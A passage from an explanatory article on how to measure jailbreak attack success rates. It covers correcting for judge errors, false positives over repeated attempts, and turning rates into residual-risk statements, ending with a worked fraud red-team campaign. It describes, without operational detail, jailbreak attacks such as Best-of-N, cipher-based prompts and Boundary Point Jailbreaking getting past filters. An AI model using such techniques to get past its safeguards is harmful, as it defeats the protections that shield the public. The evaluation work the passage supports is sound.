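Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges, together with a confidence interval, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares it with newer methods. For the HarmBench classifier, a reported 50% becomes (0.50 − 0.16) / (0.974 − 0.16), which is also about 42%. The agreement doesn't last:

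| Reported ASR | Multiplied by precision | Formula inverted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 75% | 91% |
| 50% | 42% | 42% |
| 20% | 17% | 5% |
| 10% | 8% | below 0% |

The two methods agree near 50% because Gao's answers had a reported rate of 53%, and the precision of 0.835 belongs to that mix of harmful and harmless answers. In terms of the error rates,

$$\mathrm{precision} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha}{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)}$$

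so precision depends on $\alpha$, the very thing the tester wants to know. Suppose only 5% of a model's answers are harmful. Out of 1,000 answers, the classifier would flag about 49 of the 50 harmful ones and 152 of the 950 harmless ones, for a reported rate of 20%. Its precision on this model is 24%. Multiplying by 0.835 removes 33 false successes when there are about 150.

Published results show the same effect with a much better judge. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. The most accurate was JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. On the first set, where about 53% of the answers were successes, its false positive rate was 5.8% and its precision works out at about 95%. On the second set, where 22% were successes, its false positive rate fell to 3.9%, but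 its precision also fell, to 87%, because there were about 3.5 harmless answers for every successful one.

The FAR.AI labels give a more extreme case. The judge flagged 126 of the labelled answers from Grok 4.3, and 124 of those were harmful. It flagged two of 100 answers from GPT-5.5, and neither was harmful. Multiplying GPT-5.5's reported rate of 2% by the judge's overall precision of 96% would barely change it. Inverting the formula gives an estimate slightly below zero, which can be set to zero, the correct rate for those 100 answers.

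Multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision is valid if people label a random sample of the flagged answers from the same test. The product is the share of all answers that the judge flagged and are truly harmful. It is a lower bound on the true rate because it leaves out the harmful answers that the judge missed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corrected rate would be just under 8%, even further from the true 45% than the reported rate.

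The inverted formula needs a false positive rate that applies to the new test, which isn't guaranteed either. A rambling or half-relevant answer is easier to mistake for a success than a plain refusal is, so a judge validated on a set with few plain refusals will probably have a lower false positive rate on a model that nearly always refuses. In that case, the 5% in the table is too low.

The corrected 5% is also imprecise and could be anything from 0% to about 12%. The 16% comes from about 326 harmless answers, so it has a margin of error of about four points, and the test's own 350 answers add sampling error. The range still excludes the 17% that comes from multiplying by precision.

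### Weak judges and borrowed error rates

The denominator of the correction, TPR − FPR, is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless answers equally often. The correction divides any error in the numerator by $J$, so one point of error in the reported ASR becomes 1.2 points in the corrected rate for the HarmBench classifier ($J$ = 0.81), six points for Qwen2.5-7B ($J$ is about 0.17), and nearly 20 points for Qwen2.5-3B. No realistic amount of labelling would make a corrected rate from Qwen2.5-3B usable.

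*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies what happens when a tester measures the judge's errors on one model and uses them to correct the rates of others, which saves on expensive labelling. Chouldechova and colleagues' two models, for example, are equally safe, each with a true rate of 50%. Correcting both with the judge's error rates on model A gives 50% for model A but (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%, for model B. This widens the gap between them from 14 points to 23. Using the judge's error rates on model B would have given 50% for model B.

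Fiedler found this in simulations and with real answers. In one simulation, the judge had a $J$ of 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, and the borrowed correction produced a more biased comparison than the raw verdicts. The real answers were to questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark, so the judges assessed correctness rather than harmfulness. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. In the main case study, which covered two subjects, one comparison with borrowed error rates gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive.

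Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, with its uncertainty, before trusting any correction. This requires labels for every model, which removes much of the saving. If those labels are a random sample of the test, they also allow a sturdier correction that doesn't divide by $J$. Suppose the judge flags 20% of all answers. On the labelled sample it flags 22%, while people find 8% harmful. The judge overstates the rate in the sample by 14 points, so subtracting 14 points from 20% gives an estimate of 6% for the whole test. A refined version of this method, called PPI++, performed better than the inverted formula in Fiedler's simulations when the judge was weak.

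### "A Coin Flip for Safety"

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic results on judge accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attacks on four open models with 100 requests from HarmBench. A fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT scored all the answers, and people then labelled only the ones it had flagged. The labellers rated each answer from 1 to 5 and counted a 3, meaning partial compliance, as harmful. They judged whether the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work.

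The paper gives the number of labels as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid other people to label 4,272, which adds up to 6,642. The paper also reports 1,437 answers (78%) as harmful and the other 5,205 (22%) as not harmful, but those percentages must be swapped. It says that there were fewer answers at each higher level of harm, so the counts are probably right and only about 22% of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful.

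Schwinn and colleagues tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, on 2,746 of the labelled answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each pairing of model and attack. Average accuracy was close to the 50% expected from random guessing. For all 100 requests, the paper reports 57% in the text and 53% in a caption. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for Gemma 27B.

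Moving the threshold for success didn't help. For Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge, another of the four judges, scored a random harmful answer higher than a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Random guessing would give 50%.

But the same HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate on Gao's 596 answers. Much of the difference probably comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose their answers. StrongREJECT had flagged every answer in their set, so its own accuracy on the balanced subset has to be exactly 50%. Any judge that tends to agree with StrongREJECT will also score close to 50% there. For example, two judges might correctly mark 900 obvious refusals as harmless in a set of 1,000 answers, then both flag the remaining 100, of which 50 are harmful. If people labelled only those 100, each judge would be 50% accurate on the labelled answers but 95% accurate on the full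 set.

On answers one judge had already flagged, which are the only ones that raise an ASR, four other judges could barely tell the real successes from the false ones. The results don't show that judges guess at random on ordinary answers. Some of the disagreement may also come from definitions, since the judges weren't built to apply this scale.

Schwinn and colleagues then multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision on that attack. Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request, had the highest rate before the correction and the lowest after it. They conclude that its high uncorrected rate came more from the judge's mistakes than from the model's weaknesses.

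This precision doesn't have to be carried over from another data set, because the labels come from the same attacks. The correction may still lower Best-of-N's rate too much, because it multiplies a rate per request by a precision per answer, as if each request had only one flagged answer. A request with twenty flagged answers is more likely to contain a real success than a request with one. The correction also can't add back the harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, since nobody labelled the answers it rejected. Best-of-N's last place is therefore less certain than the finding that its reported rate was inflated.

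Combining several judges didn't solve the problem. Their average score had no clear relation to the human ratings, and on some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Schwinn and colleagues also measured each judge's accuracy on the answers that all the other judges had misjudged. If the judges' errors were independent, each judge would have been as accurate on these answers as on the rest. Instead, accuracy fell to between 17% and 30% for three of the four judges.

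### How false positives build up over attempts

The error formula above assumes one attempt per request. With a best-of-K rate, a single mistaken verdict among $K$ attempts is enough to count the request as broken. If the model never gives a harmful answer and the judge's errors are independent, the probability of this is

$$1 - (1-\mathrm{FPR})^K$$

| False positive rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
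| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 16% | 16% | 83% | about 100% |

Even a 2% false positive rate in the judge would result in an ASR of 18% for a perfectly safe model with ten attempts per request. With Best-of-N's 10,000 attempts, a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would be enough to give the same model an ASR of 63%.

A judge that misclassifies one answer to a request will tend to misclassify similar ones, so its errors fall on fewer requests than independent errors would, and the total is lower. A search guided by the judge's scores can raise the total, because it selects for answers the judge accepts, including those it accepts by mistake.

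False positives inflate high attack success rates less than low ones. HACA reached 97.7% on GPT-5 with up to ten attempts. If the judge's false positive rate is 2%, the formula puts the true rate at about 97%, and with the HarmBench classifier's 16% it would still be about 87%. A model with a true best-of-10 rate of 5% would have a measured rate of 22% even with the 2% judge.

One remedy is a second judge that plays no part in the search and reads only the answer on which the search stopped, so it can err only once per request. If it also has a false positive rate of 2% and errs independently of the first, the 18% false success rate for a perfectly safe model drops to about 0.4%. The second judge will also reject some real successes. Resuming the search after each rejection would recover some of them, and the false success rate would stay at about 0.4% because both judges would still have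 to err on the same answer.

This works only if the errors differ. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the Generation Exploitation attack, they used either the judge itself or a separate scoring model to choose the best of many answers. Using the separate model lowered the ASR only modestly. There may have been few false positives to remove, or the two models may have shared mistakes, since they had the same training method and similar data. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives reason to doubt that a second AI judge is independent just because another company built it.

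Schwinn and colleagues advise collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged answer has an independent 22% chance of being a real success, which corresponds to a precision of 22%, then five contain at least one real success 71% of the time, and ten do 92% of the time. These figures are optimistic because there may be requests that the model never truly answers, and every flagged answer to such a request is false. The extra answers help most if a person reads them, since one real success is enough to show that the attack can succeed on that request.

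Without human review, a tester can still require more than one flagged answer before counting a success. With ten attempts and a 2% false positive rate, the chance of two or more false alarms on the same request is 1.6%, again assuming independence. This requirement also lowers the measured success rate of attacks that work only occasionally. If the model complies on 10% of attempts and the judge never misses, 65% of requests yield at least one harmful answer in ten attempts, but 26% yield at least two.

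Nguyen and colleagues conclude more generally that a judge validated on single answers needs another check when its scores are used to select among several answers. The tester can treat the whole procedure, including the search, selection and final verdict, as a single judge and measure the share of truly unbroken requests it counts as broken. This share is the false positive rate to use in the error formula for a best-of-K rate.

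### What a check against human labels needs

Which answers people label matters as much as how many. Labelling only flagged answers, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, measures the judge's precision but not its recall or false positive rate. Labelling unflagged answers too is not enough if the labelled sample has a different share of flagged answers from the full test. For the two models with many successes, Timm and colleagues chose 400 answers, roughly half of them flagged by the judge, and people found harm in 28% of the unflagged ones. If that share is typical but the judge flagged only 10% of the answers in the full test, it would be missing about 72% of the harmful answers, rather than the 24% it missed in the labelled sample. The tester therefore has to weight the flagged and unflagged groups by their shares of the full test before calculating the error rates.

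Rare errors also take many labels to measure. The judge made no false positives on 100 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7, but the 95% interval extends to 3.7%. Over ten attempts, a false positive rate of 3.7% could produce a false ASR of 31%. Estimating a false positive rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 harmless answers for each model.

The human labels also contain mistakes. After the first round, the FAR.AI judge and the labellers disagreed on 84 of the 600 answers. Reviewers reread these without seeing either verdict and reversed the human label on 18 of them, which lowered the judge's miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. The review could only improve the judge's measured accuracy, because nobody reread the answers on which the judge and the labellers had agreed, where both may have been wrong. Labelling mistakes matter most for the safest models. The labellers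 first marked five of the 100 answers from GPT-5.5 as harmful, and the reviewers reversed all five.

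## From a success rate to a statement about remaining risk

Even a perfectly accurate attack success rate (ASR) measures only how often attacks get a harmful answer out of a model. Residual risk also depends on how many people try and what they can do with the answer.

### What goes into residual risk

For one kind of harm over one year, a rough breakdown is

$$R = N \times p \times u \times S$$

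- $N$ is the number of times somebody sets out to get a harmful answer from the system.
- $p$ is the probability that they get one from the system as deployed, with all its safeguards.
- $u$ is the probability that the answer leads to harm that would not have happened without it.
- $S$ is the average severity of that harm, in money, lives or some other unit.

The total risk is the sum over all kinds of harm. An ASR is evidence about $p$ and leaves the other three open. Here are two invented cases with the same $p$:

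| | Crude phishing messages | Help with a dangerous pathogen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tries per year | 100,000 | 20 |
| Chance of a harmful answer | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that it leads to extra harm | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average damage in dollars | 500 | 10 billion |
| Expected damage in dollars | 50,000 | 20 million |

Halving the ASR would prevent 25,000 dollars of damage in the first case and 10 million in the second.

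The factors aren't independent, because people share jailbreaks that work reliably, which raises $N$. If a freely available model without safeguards would give the same answer, $u$ is close to zero however high the ASR is. An average over different harms can also mislead. Most of the plain requests on which GPT-5 failed in the HACA test were for pornography, so multiplying the overall ASR by the severity of a malware attack would be a mistake. Calculating the risk separately for each kind of harm is safer.

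### Successes that help nobody

Zhao and colleagues published two of GPT-5's answers to HACA's attacks as examples of harmful output. The answers explain how to run a secure residence, with advice on air filtration, housekeeping, telemedicine and "occupant satisfaction indices". They also explain how to move fragile goods through a city, with advice on shock-absorbing packaging, tamper-evident seals and humidity monitors. The goods are identified only as "[delicate cargo]", which suggests that the attack had replaced a loaded term with a harmless one.

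An attacker who knows what the term stands for could translate the advice back, but a logistics company could publish most of it, and it's hard to see what the attacker would gain. If the judge counted these answers as successes, their $u$ is close to zero. Two examples can't show how common such answers are among the 342 successes on GPT-5, and Zhao and colleagues report no human ratings that would settle it. Still, researchers usually pick strong examples for a paper, so it is a little worrying that these are so mild.

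The published scores also give a hint. HACA's category averages on GPT-5 add up to 1,632 points over the 350 requests. If all scores were whole numbers, each of the 342 successes scored 4 or 5 and each of the eight failures between 1 and 3, so between 240 and 256 answers must have scored 5. With a threshold of 5, which requires an answer to be harmful and complete, the ASR would have been between 69% and 73% instead of 97.7%. (The software stopped at the first 4, so more attempts might have turned some of those into 5s.)

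Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, call many apparent jailbreaks hallucinations. The model stops refusing, but what it writes is wrong, incoherent or off the subject. Their own judge, BabyBLUE, starts with the HarmBench classifier and then adds checks. For example, it runs code in an isolated environment and compares chemistry instructions with reference answers from experts. They had experts review 200 answers, of which 90 turned out to be harmful. Their counts give the following rates:

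| Judge | Share marked as successes | Wrong verdicts | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 45% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 47.5% | 105 of 200 | 42% |
| HarmBench classifier | 55% | 60 of 200 | 64% |
| BabyBLUE | 39.5% | 33 of 200 | 86% |

The phrase list gets more than half of its verdicts wrong, but its estimate is the closest to the true rate because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out. Half of the 200 answers came from a set that Mei and colleagues designed to be hard to judge, so errors may be less frequent in ordinary tests.

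Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, tested whether judges react to tone. They took 50 harmful questions and answers based on real criminal knowledge and replaced the facts with false ones, keeping the malicious tone. Five published judging methods, each run with four models, scored the results. On average, the judges still marked 76% of the false answers as jailbreaks. One method marked at least 98% as jailbreaks with every model, while another marked between 0% and 60%, depending on the model.

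Yan and colleagues also asked the models directly about drugs, weapons and fraud, and concluded that a high ASR doesn't show that a model has real criminal knowledge. In multiple-choice tests, the four models averaged 48% to 58% when they had to answer correctly in all three orderings of the options. When one correct answer out of three was enough, the figure rose to 82% to 84%, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign of considerable latent knowledge. But random guessing would score 58% by that standard, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The models, which include GPT-4o, are also old by now.

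### Checking whether the instructions work

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a judge called SEAV for this purpose. It splits an answer into steps, checks each step against a web search, checks whether the order of the steps makes sense, and then scores whether somebody could follow the whole procedure. They ran it on multi-step answers that four benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks:

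| Benchmark | Labelled successes | Rejected by SEAV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 26 (51.0%) |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 17 (34.7%) |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 15 (22.1%) |
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0 |

SEAV rejected 58 of the 245 answers, or 24%. Wu and colleagues point out that these are disagreements with the old labels, and that nobody independently established whether SEAV or the labels were correct.

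SEAV also accepts many wrong answers. In one test, it scored 154 answers that sounded harmful but that models had deliberately made wrong. When the judges ran on Gemini 3 Flash, SEAV accepted 42% of these answers, compared with 57% for the best of the other judges and 95.5% for StrongREJECT. When SEAV ran on GLM-5, it accepted only 18%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the results are stable across the models tested.

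An answer can also pass SEAV without being very useful, because the threshold for success is just above the score for "minimally actionable". In a follow-up check of 553 answers from the three test sets, only 60% of the relevant answers contained enough detail, such as quantities or named compounds. Vague instructions had passed because they contained nothing false.

Some responses are harmful whether or not they are correct. For hate speech and pornography, which make up 100 of HACA's 350 requests, the text itself is the harm. Wu and colleagues add that a model should refuse certain requests outright, such as those for chemical or biological weapons of mass destruction, and that even a wrong answer to one of these is a policy failure. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, getting the model to answer and getting usable help from it are two different success criteria for the attacker. A report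 can give a rate for each if it labels them clearly.

### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

Weapons advice is hard to grade, and few people are qualified to do it. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, for example in mathematics. They then applied eight jailbreaks and marked the answers. All the jailbreaks they tried on the mathematics questions got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. This loss of ability is the "tax" in the title. If it applied to every model, a high ASR would greatly overstate the danger.

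The loss of capability caused by jailbreaking seems to shrink as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Anthropic models, using multiple-choice questions on biology and other sciences. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers rather than academic papers. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hide the request in some kind of cipher, which stronger models are better at decoding. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, should not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

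Multiple-choice scores can hide part of the loss, because a model that guesses still gets some answers right. On a test with four options, a fall from 60% to 40% is a relative loss of 33%, but a loss of 57% of the model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing. Reasoning also suffered more than recall, with an average relative loss of 21.8% on the questions that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that demanded the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, where the model has to act over many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. A jailbroken model may therefore answer a factual question about as well as usual and still do badly on a long project.

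The share of counted successes that are useless answers depends on the model, the attack and the task, so discounting every ASR by a fixed amount would be a mistake. The share of useless answers is probably lower for current models than evidence from 2024 models suggests.

### The model and the deployed system

$p$ refers to the system that attackers face, whereas many tests measure the model with few of its outer safeguards. The difference can be large even when the underlying model is identical. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. An ASR for Mythos would be a poor estimate of what the public can do with Fable. It would also be a poor estimate of the risk from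 Mythos, because the people with access to it are a selected group.

Zhu and colleagues used 25 harmful biology requests on three models to test how well jailbreaks get past Anthropic's classifiers, which are filters that screen conversations. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past the classifier. An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past it 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%. With only 25 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the 92% figure runs from 75% to 98%. A refusal or a useless answer would also get past the classifier, so getting past it doesn't mean the attacker got help.

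Filters don't always reduce the attack success rate to a low level. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 52.8% on commercial vision-language models with their defences on.

Tests also tend to leave out account bans. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $a$, and each failed attempt gets the account banned with probability $b$. An attacker who keeps going until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

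$$\frac{a}{a+b-ab}$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of a ban, an attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned, even with no limit on attempts. A test that makes hundreds of attempts from an account exempt from bans therefore describes an attacker whom the company would probably have stopped. But an attacker with ten accounts would have about an 84% chance of success, so the value of bans depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

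### Why the rate can be too low

Suppose a tester runs one attack on 350 requests and none succeeds. The largest true rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time solves

$$(1-p)^{350} = 0.05$$

which gives $p$ = 0.85%. A quick approximation is three divided by the number of requests. (The Wilson interval, which is two-sided, puts the limit at 1.1%.) If people make 100,000 attempts of this kind in a year, the test is compatible with about 850 successes. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 requests, and for one in a million it takes about three million. No practical number of requests can rule out a very rare failure in this way.

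The limit of 0.85% holds only if the judge detects every successful attack. If the judge detects only 75% of them, the limit rises to 1.1%. Both limits apply only to the attack, budget and kind of requests tested.

Attackers don't choose their strategies at random. They need only one jailbreak that works, and they can learn about it from other people. For a harm that a single success could cause, the success rate of the best known attack is therefore a better guide to the remaining risk than the average, which would look reassuringly low across all the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues ran against the classifiers. Union coverage measures how many requests get through with at least one of the attacks.

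A small attempt budget also makes the rate too low. Feng and colleagues' method can extend a rate to a larger budget if the attack stays the same, but real attackers change theirs when it fails. They can also assemble a procedure from several answers that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues say that SEAV can't detect this because it judges one answer at a time. Most judges in published tests have the same limitation.

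ASR can thus overstate the risk when it is high and understate it when it is low. The two errors don't cancel out predictably. For example, a test may raise the rate by using an unusually strong attack on a model without its filters, yet leave out the most important harms, so the rate doesn't measure the risk from them.

### How developers and governments use the rates

Anthropic's recent publications make several kinds of statement about jailbreaks, only some of which are rates. In July 2026, the company brought back Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with new safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". As those controls show, a government may act on a single working technique without waiting for a rate.

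The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is good evidence that Anthropic dealt with that technique. If each attempt still had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless they were banned first.

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This wording ranks jailbreaks by how much damage they could do, which an ASR doesn't. How reassuring the statement is depends on how hard people looked and what counts as critical. Anthropic also says the classifiers still block some harmless uses, which it accepts in return for a wider safety margin.

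People can disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Without an agreed criterion for success, an outsider can't settle such a dispute by counting successful attacks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses a chain of claims to support a conclusion about risk. The relevant part concerns misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, rather than jailbreaks. Two of its eight main claims are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, for instance if models have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes. An argument about misuse could have the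 same structure, with an ASR as evidence for one claim and separate evidence for the claims about attackers, usefulness and severity.

A success rate alone also does not satisfy official guidance. Companies that sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to estimating both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk. The UK AI Security Institute, in its 2025 guidance on misuse safeguards, advises developers to start by stating what the safeguards are supposed to achieve. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system could pass a test with an ASR threshold of 5% and still have to explain why 5% is acceptable for the particular harm being tested.

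### The case for keeping the ASR

The ASR is still useful as a regression test, a fixed test that engineers repeat after every change to see whether something has got worse. Its weaknesses matter much less here because the requests, attacks, budget and judge stay the same, so a bias that affects both versions equally drops out of the comparison. If the ASR rises from 4% to 12% after an update, the update has probably weakened the safeguards, whatever the true level of risk.

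Comparing the ASRs of two versions works only if the judge makes similar errors on both. The judge might wrongly flag more answers from a new version just because they are longer or more dramatic, so a person should read some of the newly flagged answers before anyone concludes that the new version is less safe. The developer should also keep some attacks out of training, so that a fall in the ASR doesn't just reflect training on the attacks used to measure it.

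A rise in ASR is more reliable evidence about risk than a fall. A rise shows that known attacks now work better, which is bad news in itself, while a fall may only mean that the attacks are outdated. A high ASR from a low-effort public attack is also a useful warning sign, even if most of the answers are mediocre, because the next model may give attackers better ones.

### A worked campaign

Suppose a company wants to know how well its multimodal assistant resists requests for help with fraud. Fraud specialists write 5,000 requests based on reports of real abuse, and the company draws 400 at random. It chooses one automated attack in advance, using other requests. The software makes ten attempts at each of the 400, even if an earlier attempt succeeded. The filters are on, but the test accounts are exempt from bans.

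**Raw rate.** The judge flags at least one answer for 60 of the 400 requests, for an ASR of 15%.

**Judge correction.** People read all ten answers to each of the 60 flagged requests and find a harmful one for 42 of them. They also read the answers to a random 170 of the 340 unflagged requests and find four that the judge missed. That suggests about eight in all 340. The corrected estimate is

$$\frac{42 + 8}{400} = 12.5\%$$

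The 95% interval is about 9% to 17%. It accounts for uncertainty from randomly sampling these 400 requests and from the unflagged ones that nobody read.

**Budget.** By the human labels, the rate was 4% with one attempt, 9.5% with five and 12.5% with ten, so it was still rising when the test stopped. Extending the curve by Feng and colleagues' proposed method, with a fitted $\alpha$ of 0.05, gives about 22% for 100 attempts. The company should label this figure as a forecast.

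A fraud specialist reads the harmful answers and decides whether each would help somebody more than an ordinary web search would. The specialist says yes for 17 of the 42 flagged requests and for one of the four that the judge missed. The one from the missed group counts as two, so the estimate is 19 in 400, or about 5%, with an interval from 3% to 8%.

The company's monitoring suggests that people set out to get help with fraud about 2,000 times a month. If they were all as skilled as the automated attack and made up to ten attempts, about 250 would get a harmful answer and about 95 a useful one. To estimate the harm, the company also needs to know how often a useful answer leads to a fraud and how much the victims lose. If the average loss is $2,000, the expected loss is $1,900 a month if 1% of the useful answers lead to a fraud, and $38,000 if 20% do. The top of that range is twenty times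 the bottom, while the top of the interval for the rate of useful answers is less than three times the bottom. Testing more requests would therefore do little to narrow the estimate of harm, and asking fraud investigators would do more.

The monthly figure of 2,000 is also doubtful, because monitoring counts only the attempts it detects. Most real users' attempts are probably weaker than the red-team attack, but a few may be much stronger.

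"The residual risk of fraud is 15%" would be wrong in nearly every respect. The company could defend this instead:

> With filters on and account bans off, one automated attack obtained a harmful answer to an estimated 12.5% of fraud requests within ten attempts (95% interval: 9% to 17%). A specialist judged that the answers to about 5% of requests (3% to 8%) would give real help. The success rate was still rising at ten attempts. We did not test other attacks or other harms, and we do not know how often such answers lead to fraud.

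A statement about remaining risk is longer and less satisfying than a single percentage, but readers can use it. Those who worry about more patient attackers know that the success rate will be higher for such attackers, and those who believe that bans work well know that the test left bans out.

### What a report must state

A reader who wants to draw a conclusion about risk needs at least the following:

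- **The system.** The dated model version, the system prompt and the sampling settings, and which filters, monitors and account bans were active.
- **The harm.** A written criterion for success, which makes clear whether any compliance counts or only a usable answer.
- **The requests.** Their source, their number and the ASR in each category of harm.
- **The attacks.** Every attack and configuration that the testers tried, including the failures, and whether they chose the best one on separate requests.
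- **The attempts.** The budget, the stopping rule, the ASR at each smaller budget, and the ASR of the plain requests with the same number of attempts.
- **The judge.** Its instructions, its error rates against human labels on this model and this attack, and the ASR before and after correction.
- **The uncertainty.** An interval around the rate, calculated over requests rather than answers. If there were no successes, the report should give the upper limit instead of a bare 0%.
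- **The usefulness of the answers.** How many successes a qualified person read, and how many of those would have helped an attacker.
- **The rest of the risk estimate.** The evidence on how often people try, how often an answer leads to extra harm and how severe that harm is. If there is none, the report should say so and make no claim about total risk.
- **The gaps.** Known harms, languages, kinds of input and types of attacker that the test left out, and the changes to the system that would make a new test necessary.
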